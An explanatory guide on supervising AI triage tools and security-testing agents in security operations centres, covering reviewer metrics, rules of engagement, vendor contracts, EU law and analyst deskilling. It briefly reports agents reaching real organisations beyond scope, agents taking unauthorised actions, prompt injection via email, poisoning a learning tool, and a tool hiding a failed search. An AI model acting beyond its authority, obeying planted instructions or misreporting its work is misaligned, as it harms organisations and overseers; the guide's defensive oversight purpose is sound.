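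Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real tools give false reassurance. The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and mostly ran without extended reasoning. They judged short C and C++ functions without the surrounding code, which a reviewer in a real project could look at.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model, like a second analyst, adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Choosing one from another company doesn't guarantee this. Liu and Gao tested seven more models to check their first results, and in six of them false reassurance again shifted verdicts more than false alarms did. Fujiyama and Shamim found that models with a shared origin agreed only slightly more often than unrelated ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

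An error shared by two models can let more vulnerabilities through, as the figures for deepseek-chat and qwen-plus show. With true notes, they missed about 40% and 11% of the vulnerable functions in the final test. If those misses were independent, both models would miss about 4% of the functions. With false reassurance, they missed 46% and 22%, so both would miss about 10% even if their misses were still independent. If deepseek-chat also missed every function that qwen-plus missed, both would miss 22%, and deepseek-chat's review would catch nothing extra.

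qwen-plus catches more partly because it is quick to call code vulnerable. In the main comparison, it cleared only 31% of the repaired functions when it had true notes. A team that investigates everything either model flags would therefore have a lot of false alarms to review.

The team learns even less by asking the same model again. In Fujiyama and Shamim's experiment, repeating a question to the same panel of models changed 0.3% of verdicts, while replacing panel members changed the verdict in six of 34 cases. A panel can be very consistent and still be wrong, so a report that cites a panel's vote should name the models on it.

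A better use for a second model is to check individual claims. In the separate checking step, deepseek-chat rejected only 2% of true statements that a safety check was present, but 45% of true warnings. These results favour using the second model to challenge reasons for calling something safe, and relying on a person or a reproducible test to dismiss warnings. The checking model should see the code or records but not the first model's verdict. It can be the same model as the first, since deepseek-chat improved when it checked the claims in a separate step.

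The team can measure the value of a second reviewer by giving both models the same seeded findings and counting how many both get wrong. The team can't work out that number from each model's error rate alone.

### Supervising an agent on live systems

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, contrast testing agents with older tools, whose possible actions an operator could list in advance. An agent chooses its own steps, which makes its effects harder to predict, and people with little training can now run one. Even a traditional network scanner can seriously damage fragile equipment such as a power plant's control systems, so agents should test a copy of the system where possible.

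Penetration testers already work under rules of engagement, a written agreement on what they may test and how. For an AI agent, these rules have to be built in as technical limits. Happe and colleagues argue that designers should, by default, prevent the agent from taking data out or carrying out harmful operations without a person's explicit permission. They also point out that approval steps protect against accidents by well-meaning operators, but not against an operator who intends harm and approves everything.

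In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed cases in which models under security evaluation had reached real organisations. Before any test, a supervisor should therefore establish who sets the scope, what the logs will record, how soon somebody would notice a mistake, and what must change before the agent runs again.

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to test a copy of its online shop. The owner of each system has to authorise the test. The retailer can do this for its own servers but not for those of the company that processes its card payments, even though the shop connects to them. A firewall that the agent can't change should block every address outside the agreed list and keep its own record of connections to compare with the run log. The first blocked connection should pause the run and alert a named person, because reviewing the log later may be too late to prevent harm. Before restarting,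 the team should correct whatever let the agent try that address, then use a harmless decoy outside the list to check that the block and the alert both work.

### What a testing agent's report must state

Along with its confirmed findings, the agent's report needs at least the following five entries.

| Entry | Example from the retailer's test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised targets | Two servers that run the copy of the shop, 09:00–17:00 on 12 November; approved by the head of infrastructure | The signed authorisation |
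| Every system contacted | Both servers. One attempt to reach the payment company at 10:42, which the firewall blocked; run paused | Firewall and network records |
| Changes made | Two test accounts created, one file uploaded | The servers' state before and after the test |
| Clean-up | Both accounts deleted. The file remains because the agent lost access; the server team must remove it | A check by the server team |
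| Unconfirmed findings | Customers may be able to see each other's orders. A model judged this likely, but nobody has reproduced it | The stored evidence and a fresh attempt to reproduce it |

Ordinary software should fill in the list of contacted systems from network records, just as it should fill in the list of unsearched data in a case report. The list should include blocked attempts. If the agent changed nothing, the entry for changes should read "none" and include the check that established this.

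## Reporting to managers, auditors and regulators

Managers responsible for thousands of cases a month can't read every case report, so they rely on summary statistics. The easiest ones to collect, such as alerts closed and time to respond, mostly measure speed, and a tool that dismisses real attacks can improve both.

### What each measure can hide

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, suggests that organisations using AI for defence measure its precision, its recall and how often people override it. It also suggests checking whether a fall in false positives has led to more missed attacks. These measures are sensible, but any measure a team reports can mislead.

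| Measure | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Reviewers who have stopped checking, if it rises suddenly | An accurate tool also produces a high rate |
| Override rate | Types of alert the tool gets wrong | Wrong overrides count the same as right ones |
| Approval time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have opened the evidence | A screen left open over lunch looks like careful review |
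| Alerts closed | Work the tool has taken off analysts | Wrongly closed attacks raise the total |
| Time to respond | Delays in containment | It leaves out attacks nobody noticed |
| Estimated misses | Attacks among the closed alerts | A small audit that finds none looks like proof of zero |
| Reversed actions | Unnecessary containment | People complain about a blocked laptop, but rarely about a wrongly closed alert |
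| Gaps in log coverage | Systems the tool can't see | 98% coverage may still exclude the payment server |

Average time to respond is particularly misleading. Suppose a team contains eight attacks in 30 minutes each and two well-hidden ones in ten hours each, for an average of 144 minutes. Ten similar attacks occur the next month, but the tool closes the alerts for the two hidden ones. The average falls to 30 minutes because the team no longer finds the hard cases. A better measure is the share of all known attacks that the team contained within an hour. The team should revise this figure whenever it discovers an old attack.

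### Two teams with 99% agreement

An agreement rate of 99% can come from an accurate tool or an inattentive reviewer. Let e be the share of the tool's verdicts that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct verdicts that they wrongly override. Then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If reviewers almost never override a correct verdict, f is close to zero and the override rate is about e × c. Very different values of e and c can give the same rate, as these two teams show.

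| Per 1,000 reviewed verdicts | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts from the tool | 11 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers catch | About 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong verdicts that remain | 1 | 90 |

To tell the teams apart, a supervisor can plant wrong verdicts on cases with known answers and count how many the reviewers catch. If Team A catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate, c, is about 68% to 99%. If Team B catches 2 of 20, the interval is about 1% to 32%, so 20 tests per team are enough to distinguish teams this different. Dividing a team's override rate by its c gives a rough estimate of the tool's error rate.

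The supervisor should leave the planted cases out of the agreement rate. The supervisor should also have a second person check some of the overrides, because a reviewer could reach 99% agreement by rejecting one verdict in 100 at random.

### A monthly report on one page

The following report is for an imaginary retailer with 20,000 alerts a month.

> **AI triage tool: October report**
>
> **Finding:** Containment was faster in October, but the tool probably missed more attacks. Its results on planted attacks fell sharply after the vendor's model update on 1 October.
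>
> **Decision:** From 3 November, analysts will review high-risk alerts before the tool closes them. We have asked the vendor to restore the previous version.
>
> **Responsible:** Head of security operations

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed without review | 17,000 | 19,000 |
| Median time from alert to containment | 48 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Confirmed attacks | 31 | 22 |
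| Reviewers' agreement with the tool | 97% of 3,000 verdicts | 98% of 1,000 verdicts |
| Median review time | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Containment actions reversed | 14 of 45 | 9 of 31 |
| Planted attacks the tool flagged | 36 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Planted wrong verdicts reviewers caught | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Estimated misses among high-risk closures | 5 (95% interval: 0 to 28) | 25 (7 to 64) |
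| Most misses compatible with the audit of other closures | About 140 | About 155 |
| Machines that sent no logs for a day or more | 1% | 4%, including a payment server |

A manager who saw only the first six rows might conclude that the team was doing well. The fall in confirmed attacks could mean that there were fewer attacks, but it could equally mean that the tool missed more of them.

The planted cases are the best evidence that something went wrong. If the tool's true detection rate hadn't changed, a difference as large as 36 against 27 would occur only about 3% of the time. The audit estimates also suggest a problem, but they are much weaker evidence. Auditors found one missed attack in September and four in October, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

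The reviewers also got worse at catching errors. By the formula above, the tool's error rate on reviewed verdicts rose from about 3.8% to 5.7%. Errors that got past the reviewers rose from about 8 to 37 per 1,000 verdicts, although the agreement rate improved. These figures are rough because only 20 verdicts were planted each month. The report doesn't include a reason why reviewers took half as long per case, so the manager should ask for one.

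The tool shouldn't write this report unchecked. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* quotes an August 2026 draft guide from NIST, under which qualified staff should review AI-generated content before an organisation bases decisions on it. The retailer should also calculate the figures from its own records rather than take them from the tool's dashboard.

### Conditions for changing the tool's authority

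After a month of faster work, a team may be tempted to explain away a bad test result. Agreeing beforehand which results will change the tool's authority makes this harder. The retailer might use these rules.

| What happens | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| The tool flags 32 or fewer of 40 planted attacks in a month | Analysts review high-risk alerts before closure |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 12 of 20 planted wrong verdicts | The manager gives each analyst fewer reviews, and the tool gets no new permissions |
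| The tool acts outside its permissions, or its run log doesn't match independent records | The tool loses all permission to act until the team finds and fixes the cause |
| The vendor changes the model, its instructions or its tools | The new version runs without authority until it passes the tests |
| The tool flags 59 planted attacks in a row, and none of the conditions above occurs for three months | The manager may let it close one more type of alert |

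The limit of 32 allows for bad luck. A tool whose true detection rate for such attacks is 90% will score 32 or lower in about 4% of months, so the retailer can expect a false alarm roughly every two years. If the true rate falls to 70%, the tool will score 32 or lower in about 94% of months.

Widening an AI security tool's authority should require more evidence than withdrawing it. If the tool must detect all 59 attacks in a test before its authority is widened, even one that detects 99% of such attacks has about a 45% chance of failing. Such a strict test is reasonable when the tool will close alerts that nobody else sees, but excessive when it will isolate a single laptop.

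The retailer also needs enough staff to carry out a withdrawal. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 19,000 closures would take more than 3,000 hours a month. Reviewing only the 2,500 high-risk ones would take about 420 hours, or roughly three analysts working full time. If the retailer can't spare them, it can't follow its own rule. Any analyst on duty should be able to suspend the tool's permissions, but only a named manager should be able to restore them.

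After a model update, the team can run the old and new versions on the same alerts and review the alerts that the two versions classify differently. If 150 of 10,000 alerts differ, reviewing them takes about 25 hours, at 10 minutes each. This won't reveal attacks that both versions miss, so the team still has to test the new version on the planted attacks.

Megas and colleagues similarly advise organisations to define in advance what triggers the rollback of an AI component, and to confirm after recovery that accuracy and the false positive rate are back at the expected level. They also want a way to disable a compromised agent's privileges quickly. They don't suggest any thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own.

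### Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose the tool closes the alert about FIN-23, the laptop that sent 3.1 GB to an unfamiliar address, and the data turns out to be customer records. The retailer is accountable to its customers and regulators whether the tool or an analyst made the mistake. Inside the retailer, responsibility should depend on who could have prevented it.

If an analyst approved the closure, had time to check it and ignored a clear warning that process records were missing, the analyst answers for that decision. If the analyst had 72 seconds per case, the manager who set that workload is more responsible. The manager also answers for a closure that no person reviewed, because someone in management allowed the tool to close cases without review. If the tool hid a failed search that the contract required it to report, the retailer may have a claim against the vendor, but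 the retailer still has its duties to customers.

Megas and colleagues say that organisations should make a specific person responsible for an AI system's actions and identify the leaders who approve automated defensive actions. Naming these people before an incident makes it harder to blame only the person who clicked "approve".

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, requires an organisation's management body to approve its security measures and oversee their implementation. Article 20 also requires member states to ensure that this body can be held liable for infringements. A board can therefore delegate supervision of an AI tool, but it can't assume that doing so ends its own responsibility.

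A business customer's claim against the vendor will usually depend on their contract. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But individuals can use it to claim compensation only for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so a retailer couldn't use it to recover lost sales.

### What to require from the vendor

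The contract should give the buyer what it needs to test the tool, investigate mistakes and withdraw permissions. It should cover at least the following:

- **Disclosure.** The vendor states which model the tool uses, what data it covers and what help the buyer will get in an incident. Megas and colleagues recommend requiring this.
- **Updates.** The vendor gives notice before changing the model, instructions or tools, lets the buyer delay the change and keeps the previous version available.
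- **Records.** The buyer can export complete run logs, including failed searches, and keep them after the contract ends.
- **Permissions.** The buyer can grant or withdraw each action separately and can stop the tool without the vendor's help.
- **Testing.** The vendor reports how many attacks it tested and how many the tool missed, and allows the buyer to run its own tests, including prompt injection.
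- **Incident notice.** The vendor reports its own security incidents quickly enough for the buyer to meet its legal deadlines.

The buyer should also ask whether the tool learns from live activity. Megas and colleagues describe how an attacker could repeatedly trigger an alarm without doing any damage. The model may learn to treat the behaviour as harmless and stop reporting it, and the attacker could then use it in a real attack. They suggest turning off learning from live data or validating the data first.

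A small company may not get all these terms. It should insist on advance notice of updates and complete logs, because without them it can't tell whether last month's test results still apply or find out what the tool did.

### EU law: what usually applies

For most SOCs in the EU, the cybersecurity and data-protection rules matter more than the AI Act.

| Rule | Does it usually apply? | Main duty |
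|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Yes, if the organisation is in a covered sector and usually at least medium-sized | Early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Yes, if a breach of personal data is likely to put people at risk | Notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours |
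| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if automation alone makes a decision with serious effects on a person | Have a legal ground for the decision and, in most cases, let the person contest it and obtain human intervention |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Usually not, unless the tool's use counts as high-risk | Logging and human oversight |

#### Incident deadlines

NIS2 is a directive, so each country's law sets the exact rules. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The directive covers sectors such as energy, banking and health, as well as companies that run security services for others. The imaginary retailer may be outside its scope unless it also runs an online marketplace.

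The 24- and 72-hour limits start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or breach. For personal data, the European Data Protection Board interprets "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred. An unread alert probably doesn't meet that standard, but a regulator could still ask why nobody read it. The team should record when the tool raised the alert, when a person opened it and when that person confirmed the attack. Megas and colleagues also advise deciding in advance which notifications a tool can send by itself. A person should check any notification that has legal consequences.

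#### Automated decisions about employees

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Dismissing an employee because a tool classified their downloads as malicious almost certainly qualifies, but blocking their account for half an hour probably doesn't.

Having a person approve every recommendation may not avoid the rule. Under guidance endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review can't be a token gesture. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. An employer that almost always follows an insider-threat score could face the same argument. In a dispute, records of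 how often reviewers caught deliberately planted wrong verdicts would be better evidence of real review than their signatures.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 and to the deadline for reporting data breaches, so organisations should check the text in force. National employment law may also require organisations to consult staff before monitoring them.

#### The AI Act

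The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems closely match good practice in a SOC. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers before using the system in the workplace.

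However, most triage and containment tools are not high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Recital 55 says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, and a tool that also controls water pressure would struggle to meet the "solely" condition.

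This exclusion also doesn't apply to the other high-risk uses. These include systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, which could cover a product that scores employees as insider threats or an AI system that rates analysts by their approval times and test results. A simple spreadsheet of the same figures wouldn't count, because it isn't an AI system.

The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed these duties. They apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products under EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028. A retailer whose tool is not high-risk can still use Articles 14 and 26 as a checklist, though it should keep its logs for longer than six months.

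### Guidance from the United States and its allies

None of the recent government guidance on AI agents in security is legally binding. The NIST draft by Megas and colleagues is the most relevant to a SOC because one of its three parts deals with AI-enabled defence. It calls for human review of policies, incident reports and estimates of how far an attack has spread. It also calls for organisations to preserve the inputs, outputs and decision chains of their AI systems.

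The NIST profile is still an early draft, and it describes its priority ratings as subjective. NIST published it in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In mid-November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may use the voluntary profile as a benchmark for diligence. That is a reason to keep evidence of the practices it recommends, but not to treat them as legal duties.

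On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (announced by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic* (2026), this is their first joint security guidance specifically on agents. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the guidance's advice to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This advice supports giving an agent reversible actions first.

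PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. This recommendation is harder to apply in a SOC, because security logs are full of sensitive data and containment can be high-risk. A strict reading would rule out much of what SOC agents already do. A team that uses agents beyond these limits should record why, and what limits it has set instead.

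In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their authority. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and testing and securing the monitoring, which would include checking that a blocked connection alerts someone.

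The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. This excludes cases where a SOC agent disables an account because an attacker planted an instruction in an email, although the harm may be the same. A SOC's own incident policy should cover both kinds of incident.

The division of responsibility between vendors and users is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to examine how logging should change to support investigations of AI incidents. Until NIST publishes that guidance, buyers will have to settle both points in their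 contracts.

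## Keeping analysts able to do the work themselves

To catch a wrong verdict or audit a closed alert, an analyst has to know how to investigate without relying on the tool's conclusion. Analysts learn this mostly by investigating alerts, which is the work an AI triage tool takes over. A team that automates triage therefore has to give its analysts practice in some other way.

### Bainbridge's argument

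Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill, both in controlling the process by hand and in working out what has gone wrong.
3. People keep these skills only by using them, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner.
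4. When someone has to take over, conditions are probably unusual, so that person needs more skill than normal.
5. The better the automation, the less often anyone takes over. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training.

Bainbridge adds that manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly lacks that understanding, as does an analyst who inherits a half-finished case from an agent.

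Bainbridge's argument only partly fits a SOC. Analysts don't need a pilot's fast reactions, and they can usually look things up. But plant operators often know when they have to take over, whereas an analyst gets no warning when the tool closes an alert about a real attack. Analysts therefore need their skill for every review and audit, not only in emergencies. Bainbridge also doesn't estimate how quickly skills fade, so a team can't use the argument to decide how much practice is enough.

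### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills.

SOCs face the same two risks. An analyst with ten years of triage experience may get rusty, but can probably recover with practice. A new analyst who has only read the tool's reports may never have learned to investigate. In the FIN-23 case, an experienced analyst might suspect that the search for running programs returned nothing because the laptop had stopped sending records, but a new analyst may not know that this happens.

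Most analysts learn these skills through entry-level triage, which some employers are cutting. In a survey of almost 1,000 security and hiring staff, reported in SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), only 16% of organisations said AI had reduced their headcount. But where roles had changed, SOC and security analysts were the group most often cut, at 32%.

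D'Hoinne and Shoard argue in *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* that fewer entry-level jobs will leave junior staff without the experience they need for senior ones. A SOC might not notice the shortage for years, until its current senior analysts, who learned by doing the work themselves, leave.

### Two studies of doctors who worked without the AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the centres' examinations without AI in the three months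 before the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table leaves out examinations done with AI.

| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
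|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 | 1,154 |
| Found a growth, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Found a growth, after AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors became less likely to find a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas and the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

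#### Objections to the Polish result

Patients in the second period were younger (median age 59, compared with 62) and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%). Younger patients tend to have fewer adenomas and men tend to have more, so these differences have opposite effects. The odds ratio of 0.69 is already adjusted for both. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination, so other differences may remain.

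The study also included only 19 doctors and had no comparison group that never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or an existing trend could explain the drop.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) adds that two secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main result. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, stayed at about 0.06, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with a fall or rise of nearly half.

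Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have looked less carefully instead. The study didn't report how long they spent looking, which might have helped to distinguish lost skill from reduced care.

#### What the Norwegian trial adds

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. The result for experienced doctors makes a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely in Norway, but a smaller drop is still possible.

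The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI (39.5%), but the trial showed no lasting improvement. Their rate rose from 31.9% in the first phase to 36.3% in the last, largely because three doctors with below-average rates did few examinations in the last phase. That phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and one might expect doctors in training to improve in that time. AI may have held back their learning, but the trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether this happened.

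### Pilots, students and security analysts

Margondai and colleagues also describe 2014 research on pilots by Casner and others. After long use of automation, the pilots' manual flying skills remained largely intact, but they got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If the same is true in a SOC, analysts will get worse at deciding what to search for in the logs, even though they still remember how to run a search.

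*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a study of problem-solving, provides less evidence about skill loss than its design might suggest. It surveyed students and academic staff three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants reported their own AI use and confidence, and the researchers scored their answers to four maths problems.

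Accuracy was 95% on the easiest problem and 48% on the hardest. These figures compare different problems, so they don't show a decline over time, and the study had no control group. On the hardest problem, the share of participants who believed their answer was right was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. But the researchers asked about confidence only when a participant had used ChatGPT, so the two shares may cover different people.

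No published study appears to have measured skill loss in security analysts. The field evidence that Margondai and colleagues discuss comes from medicine, aviation and software engineering. They did not search security research specifically, so a small study may exist. SOC staff described such a loss in interviews with Thurner and colleagues, but nobody tested their skills.

In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Pete Shoard, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, writes that pressure to automate will weaken "foundational security analysis skills". Gartner predicts that 75% of SOC teams will experience "erosion in these skills by 2030". The article doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at 75%. It also doesn't specify how much decline counts as erosion, so nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether the forecast was right.

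### The case that AI helps analysts learn

Much of the work that AI removes teaches analysts very little. An analyst who has looked up 500 addresses won't learn much from the next one. AI can also explain an unfamiliar command, as GPT-4 did at eSentire, so a junior analyst doesn't have to ask a busy colleague.

In the SANS Institute survey, 49% of organisations said AI had reduced the time they spend on manual analysis. The time saved could go to harder cases. *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) reports on another survey, which found that AI will probably eliminate some entry-level SOC roles but also gives staff opportunities to develop more strategic skills.

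There is some support from other fields. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that doctors who used AI in their initial training later did better colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' maths skills. Calculators may be a poor comparison, though, because a language model can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

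Beginners learn more from dull alerts than optimists assume. For example, the analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study knew that students often use tunnelling services, the kind of thing people learn by handling many harmless alerts. Bainbridge also suspected that operators learn less when a display is so clear that they don't have to think about it.

An article from RSA Conference proposes turning junior analysts into "AI Engineers" who audit and tune AI instead of doing triage by hand. This would give them useful work, but the least experienced people would have to find the tool's mistakes, so they would need to learn manual investigation first. A sensible compromise is to automate lookups for experienced analysts while new ones do them by hand for their first few months.

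### Four ways to practise

None of the following methods has strong evidence from a SOC, so the choice depends mostly on what each lets people practise.

**Manual shifts.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In a SOC, an analyst could spend a few hours investigating live alerts with ordinary log searches and no AI. This maintains local knowledge while getting useful work done. But at a base rate of 0.5%, only about one alert in 200 would be an attack, and the analyst might never learn of a mistake. Bainbridge argues that people develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback, so these sessions should include some planted attacks with known answers.

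Teams can hold exercises in which everyone works for a few hours as though the AI tool had failed. These can reveal problems that individual practice won't, such as an analyst who no longer has permission to search a log. The team also has to prioritise. If the tool normally closes 19,000 alerts a month, about 105 will arrive in a four-hour exercise, but ten analysts can thoroughly investigate only about 32 in that time. The tool should keep running where the team can't see it, so that a supervisor can step in if it flags an urgent attack.

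*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotation policies that protect supervisors' attention, along with procedures that preserve their skills. A SOC could move analysts between approving actions, investigating by hand and searching for undetected attackers. This limits how long anyone spends on approvals, but it doesn't preserve investigation skills if every job consists of reading AI reports.

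**Supervised training cases.** A junior analyst investigates a replayed case by hand, reaches a verdict and explains it to a senior colleague who knows the answer. This is the best option for new analysts because they see real attack patterns and get immediate feedback. D'Hoinne and Shoard also recommend regular manual verification in initial and continuing training. Bainbridge warns that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, so the senior colleague should assess how the junior investigated as well as the verdict. The main drawback is that this takes up senior analysts' time.

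### A practice budget for ten analysts

Suppose a team has seven experienced analysts and three juniors, each with 140 working hours a month. As before, a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes.

| Activity | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Manual shifts, experienced analysts | Two four-hour blocks each | 56 |
| Manual shifts, juniors | Four four-hour blocks each | 48 |
| Supervised training cases | Eight per junior | 30 |
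| Feedback from senior analysts | 30 minutes per training case | 12 |
| Exercise with the tool switched off | Four hours for everyone, once a quarter | 13 |
| Preparing test cases | 12 a quarter, four hours each | 16 |
| **Total** | | **175** |

That is 12.5% of the team's 1,400 hours, but some of the time produces useful work. If each analyst completes 12 test cases a quarter during manual shifts, the tests take up 50 of the 104 manual hours a month. The other 54 go to live alerts that would need review anyway. With AI, reviewing those alerts might take 27 to 38 hours, based on the 30–50% saving that Banstola and colleagues estimated for the heaviest users. The net loss is therefore about 140 hours a month, or one full-time analyst's time.

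The programme costs about $8,400 a month at $60 an hour. It would pay for itself if it prevented one $20,000 loss roughly every ten weeks, but nobody knows whether it would. A team that can't afford all of it should cut the experienced analysts' manual shifts before the juniors' training cases, because the juniors have no earlier skill to rely on.

Managers also have to protect analysts' time to practise. Help Net Security's *The SOC’s visibility gap comes down to staffing* (2026) reports that most security leaders in the SANS SOC survey said management pays close attention to SOC hiring and retention, but only about a third of practitioners agreed. Managers who believe their team has time to practise should check the rota to confirm it.

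### Testing whether skill is holding

The team can measure analysts' skill by having them work through cases with known answers without AI. For example, each analyst could get six attacks and six harmless cases a quarter. The harmless cases are necessary because an analyst who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

If the cases in one quarter are harder than those in the other, the difference could look like a change in skill. To avoid this, the team can prepare two sets of 12 cases. Half the analysts take set A in the first quarter and set B in the second, and the other half take them in the opposite order. Nobody should discuss the cases until both quarters are over.

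Ten analysts judge 60 attacks in total each quarter. If they recognise 48 in the first quarter and 36 in the second, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2–3% of the time. A drop from 48 to 42 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the team would need about 290 attacks in each period, which would take nearly five quarters to collect. The test can reveal a large drop in skill within months, but a slow decline could go unnoticed for years. The test is also far too small to rank individual analysts.

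The team should compare these results with how often analysts catch wrong verdicts planted in the tool's output. If analysts still recognise attacks on their own but miss more of the wrong verdicts, they are probably deferring to the tool, and more manual practice may not help. If both results fall, lost skill is the more likely explanation, and the team should increase manual practice.

Juniors should be improving, so steady results are a bad sign. Three juniors judge only 18 attacks a quarter, so the juniors' scores will be less informative than the senior analysts' notes on how the juniors investigated.
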